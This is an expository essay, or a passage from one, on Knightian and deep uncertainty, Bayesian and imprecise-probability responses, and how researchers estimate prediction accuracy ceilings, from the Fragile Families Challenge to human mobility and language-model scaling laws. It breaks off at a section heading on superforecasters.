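Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. *A priori* probabilities come from counting equally likely cases, as with dice. *Statistical* probabilities come from records, as when an insurer counts fires among similar buildings. *Estimates* are judgements about situations that cannot be usefully grouped with others. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer can make calculations about the parts he can measure, but Knight thought it "manifestly meaningless" to calculate the chance that his final judgement is wrong, because too few other decisions resemble this one.

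Knight called measurable uncertainty *risk*, kept the word *uncertainty* for the unmeasurable kind, and based a theory of profit on the difference. A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat breakage as a fixed cost, like glass or labour. A manufacturer facing unmeasurable uncertainty has no such figure to enter in his accounts, and he earns a profit if his judgment turns out to be right.

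Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty less strictly than many later writers, who treat them as opposites. He wrote that the difference between estimates and statistical probabilities is "a matter of degree only", since no two buildings are exactly alike and almost every decision resembles some others. He also thought that someone facing a single, isolated case will act on an estimate just as they would on known odds.

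In *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024) trace Knight's sharp split between risk and uncertainty to his logic professor, James Creighton, who taught students to remove ambiguity by dividing a term into A and not-A. Calling uncertainty "unmeasurable" therefore separates it from risk without describing it. In Knight's full account, as they read it, the future is partly undetermined, and people have partial knowledge and act on subjective beliefs. Only the undetermined future would keep Laplace's demon from predicting perfectly. People's partial knowledge can improve with new data.

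### Small worlds and Ellsberg's urn

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if they assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and a value to every result, and chose the option with the highest expected value. An observer could then work out even the manufacturer's odds from the bets he would accept.

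The proof requires a complete list of the states and of what each choice would lead to in each one. Savage's example was a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. There are two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three choices (break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away). Savage called a simplified setting like this a *small world*. He thought nobody could apply the method to a whole life, or even to a picnic, because the full list would be far too long. So the theory applies only after somebody has decided which possibilities to include.

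In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, showed that people resist assigning single probabilities even when there are only a few possible outcomes. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player chooses between winning $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and winning $100 if it is black. The player then chooses between $100 for "red or yellow" and $100 for "black or yellow".

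Many people choose red over black, and then "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Both times they pick the option with known odds, which are one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers red to black must give black a chance below one third. Someone who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" must give "red or yellow" a chance below two thirds, and because red has one third, yellow must have less than one third. Black and yellow would then total less than two thirds, but their known total is exactly two thirds.

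Ellsberg reported that Savage himself had chosen this way and, after thinking it over, wanted to keep his choices. Such choices show that people see a difference between known and unknown odds that a single probability cannot express, though a defender of Savage's rules can still call the choices a mistake.

The accuracy ceiling for the urn is also unknown. The player doesn't know how the organiser chose the balls, so the true chance of black, p, could be anything from zero to two thirds. The irreducible part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), could therefore be anything from zero to 0.25. A player who forecasts one third might be at the ceiling or might expect a score up to 0.11 worse than the best possible. The player could learn which by repeatedly drawing balls and putting them back, but not by thinking harder about the urn.

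### What analysts mean by deep uncertainty

Most policy analysts now use the definition of deep uncertainty that Lempert, Popper and Bankes gave in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Uncertainty is deep if at least one of the model, the odds and the value of the outcomes is unknown or in dispute. In Ellsberg's urn, only the odds are unknown. In larger decisions, the people involved may even disagree about what the system is and which problem they are trying to solve, as Kwakkel points out in *Managing deep uncertainty*.

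Disagreement about values makes a decision harder, but it doesn't make a forecast less accurate. Two ministers can agree that a dam has a 1% chance of failing and still disagree about whether to build it. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* gives a shorter definition of deep uncertainty that mentions only models and likelihoods, the parts that limit prediction.

*Entrepreneurship as Agreement Under Uncertainty* proposes treating uncertainty as a condition of a group. On this view, people face risk if they agree on the future possibilities and can act on them together, and uncertainty if they can't agree. This test can mislead when applied to prediction, because two people who disagree about a long multiplication can settle it by calculating, and a committee can agree on odds that are badly wrong. Disagreement is good evidence of deep uncertainty only after people have shared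 their data and worked out what the data imply.

Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel place five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. The usual version of the scale runs as follows.

| Level | What people know about the future | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One outcome, within a narrow margin | The time of tomorrow's high tide |
| 2 | Several outcomes and their odds | The suit of a face-down card |
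| 3 | Several outcomes, ranked by likelihood but without exact odds | A leadership contest with one clear favourite |
| 4 | Several outcomes that nobody can rank | Black or yellow in Ellsberg's urn |
| 5 | Only that the list of outcomes may be incomplete | A sealed box from an unknown sender |

Analysts usually call only the last two levels "deep". Walker and colleagues quote the systems analyst Edward Quade, who thought chance variation was "among the least of our worries". He was more concerned about human factors and the state of the world, for which nobody has the odds.

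### Possibilities missing from the list

People facing the sealed box know neither the odds nor all the possible outcomes. Knight also allowed for events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them would hardly count as a mistake.

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Richard Ngo imagines someone two hundred years ago asking whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023. Even if they had considered every science they knew and every future science they could imagine, they would very probably have left out computer science.

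Ordinary probability theory does not fill in an incomplete list of outcomes. *Bayes's rule*, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, only moves probability between possibilities already on the list. A possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and if it comes true, the forecaster's log loss is infinite.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule that when someone adds a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones should stay in the same proportions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the box contains a book, a 30% chance that it contains a gift and a 20% chance that it contains a misdirected order, and then realises that it might contain something dangerous. If they give the new possibility 10%, the others fall to 45%, 27% and 18%. The rule doesn't determine whether the new possibility should get 10%,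 1% or 60%.

Computation can help with part of this problem. People often overlook combinations of things they already know about, and a program can generate them quickly. In *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence*, Smith (2016) observed that AI methods still assumed a complete list of future possibilities, which a program then searched. Today's language models don't need a user to supply that list, and they can suggest possibilities the user hasn't considered but others have written about. But a longer list doesn't give the odds of each possibility, and it may still omit the outcome that occurs.

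### A million runs of the wrong model

A program that goes through every world gets the right odds for cards or coin-flipping voters because the rules of the game determine which worlds are possible. Under deep uncertainty, somebody has to write a model first, and the program can only generate worlds that the model allows.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, but the model leaves out something important, so the event happens in only 30% of its simulated worlds. An estimate from n independent runs has a typical sampling error of √(m(1 − m)/n), where m is the model's own probability for the event. With m at 30%, that error is about 5 percentage points for 100 runs and about 0.05 points for a million. The extra runs bring the estimate closer to 30%, which is still 20 points from the true chance.

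Extra runs barely improve the forecaster's expected Brier score, which is the sum of 0.25 of irreducible error, 0.04 from the model's mistake, and the square of the sampling error. The total is 0.2921 with 100 runs and 0.2900 with a million. Ten thousand times as much computing therefore removes only 0.0021 and leaves the 0.04 unchanged. It also shrinks the usual 95% margin of error from about nine points either side of 30% to about a tenth of a point, so the wrong answer looks much more precise.

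The forecaster is also wrong about the best possible score. Under risk, the odds that give the forecast also determine that score. A forecaster who trusts the 30% model would calculate it as 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and expect to achieve it. The real minimum is 0.25, and the forecaster's actual expected score is 0.29. Comparing the forecasts with a series of real events would reveal both errors, but nothing in the simulation would.

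Using several models helps if they make different mistakes. If they all leave out the same thing, so does their average.

The share of simulated futures in which something happens is not necessarily its probability, either. Planners in the Sacramento region tested a 2016 transport plan against 10,000 modelled futures, with different fuel prices, levels of employment and numbers of zero-emission vehicles. If the plan had failed in 300 of those futures, its chance of failing would not necessarily have been 3%, because the share depends on the ranges of prices and other inputs the planners chose. Lempert and colleagues instead use large sets of simulations to look for plans that work well across many futures. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) warns that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

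### Odds for anything, including "something else"

*Bayesians*, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, hold that probability still applies when the odds are unknown. Anyone can state odds about anything, reserve some probability for "something else", and let other people score the result. For the sealed box, someone might give a book 50%, a gift 25%, a misdirected order 15% and anything else 10%. After a few hundred such boxes, an observer could check whether the contents were missing from the list about one time in ten. If they were missing twice as often, the forecaster could double the reserve.

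Knight had already anticipated much of this reply. He wrote that when decisions are too different to group by subject, we can still group them by the person who made them, and that people constantly judge each other's reliability in this way.

The reply works well when the questions come from a familiar field, but a good record with parcels is much weaker evidence about a field where nobody has a record. The reserve also covers only the chance of a surprise, not what the surprise will be.

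A forecaster with no record might start by treating all possibilities as equally likely, but the answer depends on how they divide the possibilities. Suppose a disaster happens only if all four safeguards fail. Treating "disaster" and "no disaster" as equally likely gives a 50% chance of disaster, while treating each safeguard as an independent coin flip gives about 6%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a layered model of this sort for existential risk from AI. He argues that indifference leads to a higher probability than one might first expect, because of how the layers are related.

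### Every computable model at once

The strongest version of the Bayesian reply includes every model instead of choosing one. For a simple case with two models, suppose a forecaster faces a long series of events, each with a true chance of 50%, and starts by giving equal weight to the 30% model and a 50% model. After each event, Bayes's rule shifts weight towards the model that gave the higher probability to what happened.

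A forecaster who stayed with the 30% model would have an expected extra log loss of 0.087 per question, or about 87 over a thousand questions. The mixture's total extra loss is at most ln 2, or about 0.693, however long the series is. This is because the mixture always gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least half the probability that the better model does, and halving a probability adds ln 2 to the log loss.

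Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, extends this idea to every computable model. Write K(ν) for the length in bits of the shortest program for a model ν, and give that model a weight of 2^(−K(ν)). If μ is the true process and x is any sequence of outcomes, the mixture ξ satisfies

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

The inequality holds because μ is one of the models in the sum and the other terms cannot be negative. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that, compared with a forecaster who knew the true process from the start, the mixture has a total extra log loss of at most

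K(μ) ln 2

If the shortest program for the true process is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 693. Across a million yes-or-no predictions, that averages less than 0.0007 per prediction.

Uncertainty about the model shrinks as data arrive, so nobody has to pick the right model in advance, but the irreducible error of the true process remains. Even unawareness causes no trouble, because every computable possibility is already on the list.

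But this guarantee requires a great deal of data. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives an extra log loss of at most ln 2 per question. For a 1,000-bit process, Solomonoff's bound is no better until the thousandth question. The earlier questions can be about other subjects, since the mixture treats everything observed so far as one long sequence. But the bound limits only the total loss, so much of it could fall on the one question that matters, such as whether the manufacturer should enlarge his works.

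The bound also applies only if a program could compute the probabilities of the true process, and nobody can check whether our world meets this condition. The mixture is also uncomputable, because calculating it exactly would require knowing which programs eventually finish.

Finally, the length of a program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters every K(ν) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But someone could design a language in which their favourite theory has a very short program, and with little data that choice could decide the forecast. Nobody can calculate K(μ) for an unknown process, so even someone with a machine that ran Solomonoff's method would not know how much extra loss was still to come.

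### Declining to give one number

Some philosophers think a single probability is often the wrong thing to ask for. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* that picking one number is arbitrary when the evidence does not settle how to weigh conflicting considerations. He represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, called a *representor*. One outcome counts as more likely than another only if it is more likely under every distribution in the set. For Ellsberg's urn, every distribution would give red a probability of one third, but the probability of black would range from zero to two thirds.

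Someone with this attitude responds differently to a little extra evidence than someone who thinks two outcomes are equally likely. Suppose one black ball is added to the urn. A player who thought red and black were equally likely should now prefer black, but a player who allows for the full range of chances still can't rank them. DiGiovanni illustrates this with the question of whether pausing AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He argues that someone who has no idea which way the effect would go should still have no idea after an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000.

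DiGiovanni accepts that the edges of the set are arbitrary too, but he thinks a range is less arbitrary than a point. But the choice of edges can matter a great deal. Suppose the player's set includes every possible starting opinion about the urn, including near-certainty that it holds only one black ball. Drawing balls will then hardly narrow the range of chances, because for any number of draws, the set includes some opinions too firm for those draws to change much. To learn from the draws, the player has to exclude the firmest opinions, and nothing about the urn determines where the cutoff should be.

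Ranges are also hard to score. Teddy Seidenfeld and two colleagues showed in 2012 that no single-number score can reward an honest range the way the Brier score rewards an honest probability. DiGiovanni does not think performance can settle whether to use ranges or precise probabilities because, he argues, the claim that precise beliefs lead to better decisions already assumes some precise beliefs. This is a fair point about one-time decisions. In a long series of similar questions, however, the outcomes show which forecaster scored better without anyone having to agree on a probability beforehand. DiGiovanni's doubts are strongest about unfamiliar fields, where no such series exists.

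Ngo still wants people to give probabilities, but also to explain what the numbers include. Under what he calls *inside-view norms*, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under *Knightian norms*, they also allow for flaws in the model that they can't identify. He suggests that the clearest report under Knightian norms would be "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", where Z would depend on things like how many successful predictions the person has made. Someone who announces a 90% chance of catastrophe from AI may be reporting only what their model implies, while listeners who follow Knightian norms hear a claim to know more about the future than anyone could.

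To turn such a report into a single forecast, the forecaster also needs the probability they would give if the model were unsound. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a 90% chance, and the forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is sound. If they would otherwise say 50%, the overall forecast is 74%, but if they would otherwise say 90%, it stays at 90%. One commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* likewise argues that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if one has some other reason to expect a good outcome.

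### Can AI reduce Knightian uncertainty?

In management research, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues' *Are the Futures Computable?* (2025) divides the Knightian uncertainty facing new businesses into four problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. Roughly, entrepreneurs lack relevant facts, cannot in practice tell how events will unfold, deal with people who do new things, and have rivals who react to them. The paper concludes that these problems limit what AI can do for entrepreneurs, and it calls the areas where this happens computationally irreducible.

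More computing power can help an entrepreneur find recorded facts by searching millions of documents, and faster simulation can help work out how events will unfold if the model is good. But new ideas and rivals' reactions may not exist yet when the entrepreneur has to decide. "Computational irreducibility" is a poor name for this difficulty, because a computer can simulate an irreducible process from its starting state, but nobody has the starting state for a rival's reaction to next year's product.

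In *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*, a commentary published before the printed version of the original article, Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) responded that AI calls for a change in the concept itself. Knight's own scheme gives this some support. For Knight, a decision is uncertain because nobody can find enough similar cases, and a machine may find similarities that people miss. A bank that once judged each small business on its own merits might now compare it with a million others, which would turn an estimate into a statistical probability. But the bank would need records of those businesses as well as a computer.

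In *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, Weiser and von Krogh make a more modest case for AI as an aid to human decisions. They argue that it can scan for new developments, suggest creative alternatives and model scenarios. A tool can help with all of these without giving reliable odds.

Better prediction also might not remove uncertainty from business as a whole. Knight argued that profit disappears when everyone can foresee a change, because competitors bid up costs in advance. If every firm buys the same forecasting tool, firms can no longer profit from its forecasts and have to look for profit in what the tool cannot predict.

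### A difference of degree, with one exception

For most questions, deep uncertainty differs from risk in degree. Before a new type of rocket first flies, engineers can only estimate its chance of failure, partly by comparing it with other rockets. After 200 flights and four failures, an insurer can put the chance at about 2%, give or take a percentage point, if the design stays the same. Uncertainty turned into risk gradually as the record of flights grew, and a faster computer could not have produced that record before the first launch.

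An incomplete list of outcomes comes closer to a difference in kind than unknown odds do. When only the odds are unknown, a forecaster can often still state their limits, such as zero to two thirds for a black ball, and calculate the best and worst expected scores. When an outcome is missing from the list, the forecaster has no such limits. A reserve for "something else" puts a number on the gap, but that number is only as good as the evidence about past surprises. An insurer can base the reserve for a new rocket on the unexpected failures of earlier rockets. For the first machine of an entirely new kind, the insurer can only draw comparisons with quite different machines and has to judge how informative those comparisons are.

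## How a ceiling is estimated, and why estimates move

The rules of a card game fix how well anyone can predict the next card. Nobody has such rules for a teenager's school grades or a commuter's movements, so researchers have to estimate the accuracy ceiling from data. Their estimates can be too high or too low, and models have sometimes exceeded a published ceiling.

### 160 teams and one dataset

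The most direct way to estimate a ceiling is to give many people the same data and see how well the best of them predicts. Forecasting tournaments do this with world events. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) used this method to study family life in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Their Fragile Families Challenge drew on a long-running study of American children born in large cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They were also given six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes were the child's grade point average (GPA) and "grit", the household's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training.

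The organisers scored the entries from 160 teams with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of always predicting the training average)

On the R² scale, a perfect forecaster scores 1 and someone who always guesses the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error (the root-mean-square error) is only about 11% smaller than if one always guessed the average. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many of the other entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

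For the three yes-or-no outcomes, R² compares Brier scores. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that these R² values are hard to compare because some events were more common than others. In the training data, 21% of carers had lost a job but only 6% of families had faced eviction. At those rates, an R² of 0.05 lowers the Brier score by about 0.008 for layoffs and 0.003 for evictions.

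A winning score shows only that the ceiling is at least that high. Salganik and colleagues had some evidence that the winners were close to it. The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were much closer to each other than to the truth, and combining the predictions improved them little. The size of the error depended mostly on which family was being predicted and only weakly on the method.

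However, all the teams learned from the same 2,121 families. Suppose twenty yes-or-no answers in the survey completely determined an outcome, but each combination of answers had its own arbitrary result. There would be about a million combinations, and 2,121 families could cover at most 0.2% of them. Every team would then do badly, and their predictions would look alike, even though the survey contained everything that mattered.

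### Interviews with forty families

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) held 114 interviews with 73 people from 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They chose many children whose GPA was far above or below the best algorithm's prediction, and some whose GPA was close to it. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's predicted or actual GPA.

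Some of the events that seemed to matter happened after age nine, when the data used for the predictions ended. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died, her mother became depressed and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted GPA of 3.15 but reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

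Other facts existed early enough to inform the predictions, but the survey missed them. Lola's GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04, perhaps because her grandparents and an elderly neighbour helped her. Hennessey answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. That answer did not distinguish a distant relationship from one with physical fights and calls to the police. Her GPA was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

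These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who already knew how things had turned out. Other children lose a parent and stay in school. Lundberg and colleagues say only that such events may have caused the unexpected grades. Confirming this would require showing that the same information improves predictions for other children. The team also found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

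They split the expected squared error much as the earlier algebra split the Brier score. The irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among children with the same survey answers. The rest, which they call *learning error*, is how far the predictions are from the true averages for those groups. More cases reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. For a given outcome, only new or better-measured features can reduce the irreducible error, but adding them may increase the learning error by giving the model more to learn. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed only simple effects and interactions between pairs, the model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate.

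Learning error is broader than the approximation error defined earlier. Someone with a perfect method and unlimited computing power would still not know the true averages after seeing only 2,121 children. Part of the learning error therefore also comes from missing information, and more computation cannot remove that part.

### Identical records, different outcomes

Another way to estimate a ceiling is to look for people with identical records. A model given only those records has to make the same prediction for two people with the same record. If their GPAs turn out to be 2.0 and 3.0, the best single prediction is 2.5, which is half a point off for each of them.

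In general, if Y₁ and Y₂ are the outcomes of two people picked at random from those with the same record, then

irreducible error = ½ × average of (Y₁ − Y₂)²

Suppose cases are matched in pairs so that both cases in a pair have the same records. For yes-or-no outcomes, the lowest expected Brier score that any method using those records can achieve is half the share of pairs whose outcomes differ. If 30% of the pairs differ, the minimum is 0.15. This can be calculated without first finding the best algorithm.

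Identical twins share almost all their DNA, but when one twin has schizophrenia, the other has it too in only about a third to a half of cases. If the figure is 40% and 1% of people have the condition, exactly one twin has it in 1.2% of pairs. The lowest possible Brier score for a forecast from DNA is then about 0.006, compared with 0.0099 for forecasting a 1% chance for everyone. Most twins also grow up together, so adding facts about their shared upbringing would not get a forecaster below 0.006 either.

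The weakness of this method is that detailed records rarely match. As Lundberg and colleagues point out, even if all 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be far more possible records than people who have ever lived. Researchers can accept near matches, but then some of the variation in outcomes may come from the remaining differences between the records, which makes the floor look too high. Mistakes in the recorded outcomes also make it look too high if the aim is to predict what really happened. In the Challenge, for example, the children reported their own grades.

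Researchers can also match people on a few broad characteristics, but the resulting limit on prediction applies only to those characteristics. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R² of just 0.013 for the best prediction of individual lifespan from core sociodemographic data, with most predictions falling between 76 and 82 years. Predictions based on the same people's medical records would have a different ceiling.

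### From entropy to accuracy

For long sequences, such as the places a person visits, researchers often use Fano's inequality to turn entropy into a limit on accuracy. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, set out the derivation. Suppose a person could go to any of C places next, and the most likely one has probability Π. The best guess is then right with probability Π. For a given Π, the entropy is greatest when the other C − 1 places are equally likely, so the entropy S, in bits, satisfies

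S ≤ −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(C − 1)

The right-hand side falls as Π rises from 1/C to 1, so setting the two sides equal gives the highest accuracy compatible with the entropy. Because the function is concave, the same limit holds for averages over many histories. With 50 possible places and an entropy of 0.76 bits, accuracy can be at most 93%.

Chaoming Song and colleagues applied this method in 2010 to the phone records of 45,000 people, using the cell tower nearest to each person in each hour as their location. They estimated the entropy with a technique from data compression. For each point in a person's record, it finds the shortest sequence of places starting there that has not appeared earlier. If these sequences are long, the person is repeating old routines and the entropy is low. The resulting limit on accuracy averaged 93%.

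Much of that figure comes from people staying where they are, as *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) observes. A forecaster who says that someone asleep at home at 2 a.m. will be there at 3 a.m. is nearly always right. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (2016), Ikanovic and Mollgaard instead estimated the limit for predicting which new place a person would go to next, and found it was about 71%. The limit also depends on the size of the places. Xu and colleagues describe a GPS study in which it rose from about 90% to 93% when the researchers used larger map squares.

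Another correction concerns C, the number of possible places. Song and colleagues counted every place someone had visited, but nobody can cross a country in a few minutes. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites work that counted only the places within reach, which lowered the limit to between 81% and 85%. By the formula, if the entropy stays at 0.76 bits, cutting C from 50 to 5 lowers the limit from 93% to 88%.

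### Models that beat the limit

Some models have exceeded the supposed limits on their accuracy. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 500,000 phone users with an estimated limit of 88%. A simple model that used only a person's current location was right 91% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues then tested seven types of model on data from Lyon, the Lake Geneva region and Beijing. Recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier places, beat the calculated limit on all three datasets.

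If the models and the calculations used the same information, these limits must have been too low, because no method can beat a correct limit on average. Kulkarni and colleagues blame the assumption that a person's next move depends only on the last few places visited, and a compression technique that misses connections between distant parts of the record. Missing those connections makes the entropy estimate too high and the limit too low.

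Fano's inequality is a proven theorem, and the compression technique gives the right entropy for an endless record whose statistical pattern never changes. But a few months of someone's movements can be far too short for an accurate estimate. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) adds that the inequality is meant for a source whose probabilities are known, and researchers do not know the probabilities of human movements.

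Short records can also produce a limit that is too high. *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge* gives the example of a person who visits places a, b, c, d and e, once each. Another common entropy measure uses how often each place leads to each other place. No place in this record has had more than one successor, so the calculated entropy is zero and the person appears to be 100% predictable, even though nothing in the record shows where they will go after e.

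### The constant in a scaling law

Researchers can also plot how scores improve with more resources and estimate where the curve will flatten. Language models predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and their log loss falls as developers use larger models and more training text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this *scaling law* to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

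L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains, so E might be read as the entropy of the text. The 2022 estimate of E was 1.69 per token, using natural logarithms, which is the uncertainty of a choice among about 5.4 equally likely tokens.

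Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the software for fitting the curve had stopped too early. The published margins of error were also too narrow. They would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but Hoffmann's team had probably run fewer than 500. The new estimate of E was about 1.82, equivalent to a choice among about 6.2 equally likely tokens.

The two formulas predict similar losses for real models. For Chinchilla, the DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.94 and the new one predicts 1.97. But the original formula puts the loss 0.25 above E and the new one puts it only 0.16 above, so correcting the fit reduced Chinchilla's apparent room for improvement by more than a third.

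*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) fits a different curve to estimate the loss that would remain if models could use unlimited preceding text. The estimates vary with both the model and the text.

| Model | Text | Fitted floor per token (natural logs) | Fitted floor per character (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Web pages (C4) | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Llama | Web pages (C4) | 2.35 | 0.76 |
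| Qwen | Web pages (C4) | 2.48 | 0.84 |
| DCLM | Web pages (C4) | 2.70 | 0.71 |
| OLMo | Wikipedia | 2.20 | 0.69 |
| OLMo | Poetry | 3.28 | 1.20 |

Poetry may really be harder to predict than an encyclopedia, but the first four rows use the same collection of web pages. If the fits measured the entropy of that text, those rows would have the same figure per character. The figures per token are even less comparable, because models divide text into tokens differently. DCLM has the highest floor of the four per token and the lowest per character.

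A model's measured loss is an upper bound on the true conditional entropy, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes. A fitted constant like E may not be an upper bound, because it describes models that nobody has trained and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A curve can also flatten well above the entropy, as it would for the pseudorandom string described earlier.

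The average entropy per letter of language may not level off above zero. Wolfgang Hilberg suggested that the total entropy of a text grows roughly with the square root of its length. The average per letter would then halve each time the text's length quadrupled, approaching zero. *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate* (2016) discusses this hypothesis without endorsing it. Direct estimates cannot easily settle the question because they converge extremely slowly, as *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) explains. *Computing Entropy Rate Of Symbol Sources & A Distribution-free Limit Theorem* (2014) reports 1.05 bits per letter for the King James Bible, where an earlier method had given 1.73.

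### Deciding where to spend effort

Yan and Rahal go further, arguing from this kind of difficulty that nobody can know whether all the removable error is gone. They count error as irreducible only if it would remain with a perfect model, perfect measurement of the outcome, and perfect and complete features. Nobody can list the data that future researchers will be able to collect, so nobody can say how much error is irreducible.

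New kinds of data sometimes turn out to be useful. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions came close to or surpassed those from genetic data or expert assessment. Someone estimating a ceiling from ordinary survey answers could not have allowed for what the essays would add.

Yan and Rahal are right about the best prediction that any future data might allow. But a ceiling is easier to establish for a stated set of information. The twins give good evidence about the ceiling for forecasts from DNA, even if researchers later learn to measure other things. In a statement from the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, Rahal also said that we can never truly know models' accuracy "until they make perfect predictions". That goes too far, because testing a model on new cases measures its accuracy directly, though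 it doesn't show how much better another model could do.

Xu and colleagues think ceilings are useful for deciding where to spend effort. If the best algorithm is far below the ceiling, they recommend working on better algorithms. If it is already close, they say that more work on algorithms is not worthwhile, even if accuracy is low. This advice is sensible when the data are fixed, and Yan and Rahal's argument about future data does not undermine it. But the estimate of the ceiling can be wrong. Developers who trusted the limits that Kulkarni and colleagues tested would have stopped too early, since neural networks later exceeded those limits.

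Being close to a ceiling is also a reason to look for new information or ask an easier question. Xu and colleagues imagine farmers who need forecasts that are 80% accurate, in a place where such accuracy is possible only up to ten days ahead. They conclude that investing in monthly or quarterly forecasts would be worthless to these farmers. Their conclusion holds for forecasts of the weather on a particular day, but a forecast of total seasonal rainfall has a different ceiling.

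Researchers can often decide what to try next without estimating a ceiling. Lundberg and colleagues suggest varying the features, the outcome or the number of cases and measuring how the error changes. Yan and Rahal also want experiments that vary the information. If a model trained on all the families does clearly better than one trained on half of them, collecting more cases will probably help. If it does not, and very different methods give similar scores, new features are more likely to help.

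In the Fragile Families Challenge, the four-variable model performed well enough to suggest that a more elaborate algorithm would add little with the same data. This result doesn't show whether money would be better spent on studying more families or on asking new questions, and the interviews did not identify a few obvious questions to add. An agency that has to act now has a simpler decision, for which Salganik and colleagues advise checking whether the achievable accuracy is good enough for the purpose and whether a complex model improves on a simple one by enough to justify its cost.

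## How much room is left above human forecasters

Nobody can calculate the accuracy ceiling for a question like "Will this government fall by December?", because nobody knows the true conditional odds. The best human forecasters might be close to that ceiling, in which case faster computers could make forecasts cheaper but hardly more accurate. They might also be far below it, in which case an AI system could do much better than people who have the same news.

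### The argument that people are already close

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account of superintelligence for neglecting uncertainty. Any model of the world has to leave things out, he argued, and the resulting errors build up as the model looks further ahead. Past some point they make the forecast useless, and extra computing power no longer helps. Lawrence expected this to limit intelligence, since good decisions depend on predicting their results. But he tended to agree with Bostrom that the limit lies far above human ability, and he noted that machines already forecast the weather far better than people do.

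Heninger and Johnson, who argued that chaos would limit even a superintelligence, apply this argument to particular tasks. If the best possible performance on a task is low, people may already be close to it, and a superintelligence would do little better.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that geopolitical forecasts have a high irreducible error and that people are already near that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software tools. This is the most useful version of the argument because forecasting results could prove it wrong.

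### What superforecasters showed about everyone else

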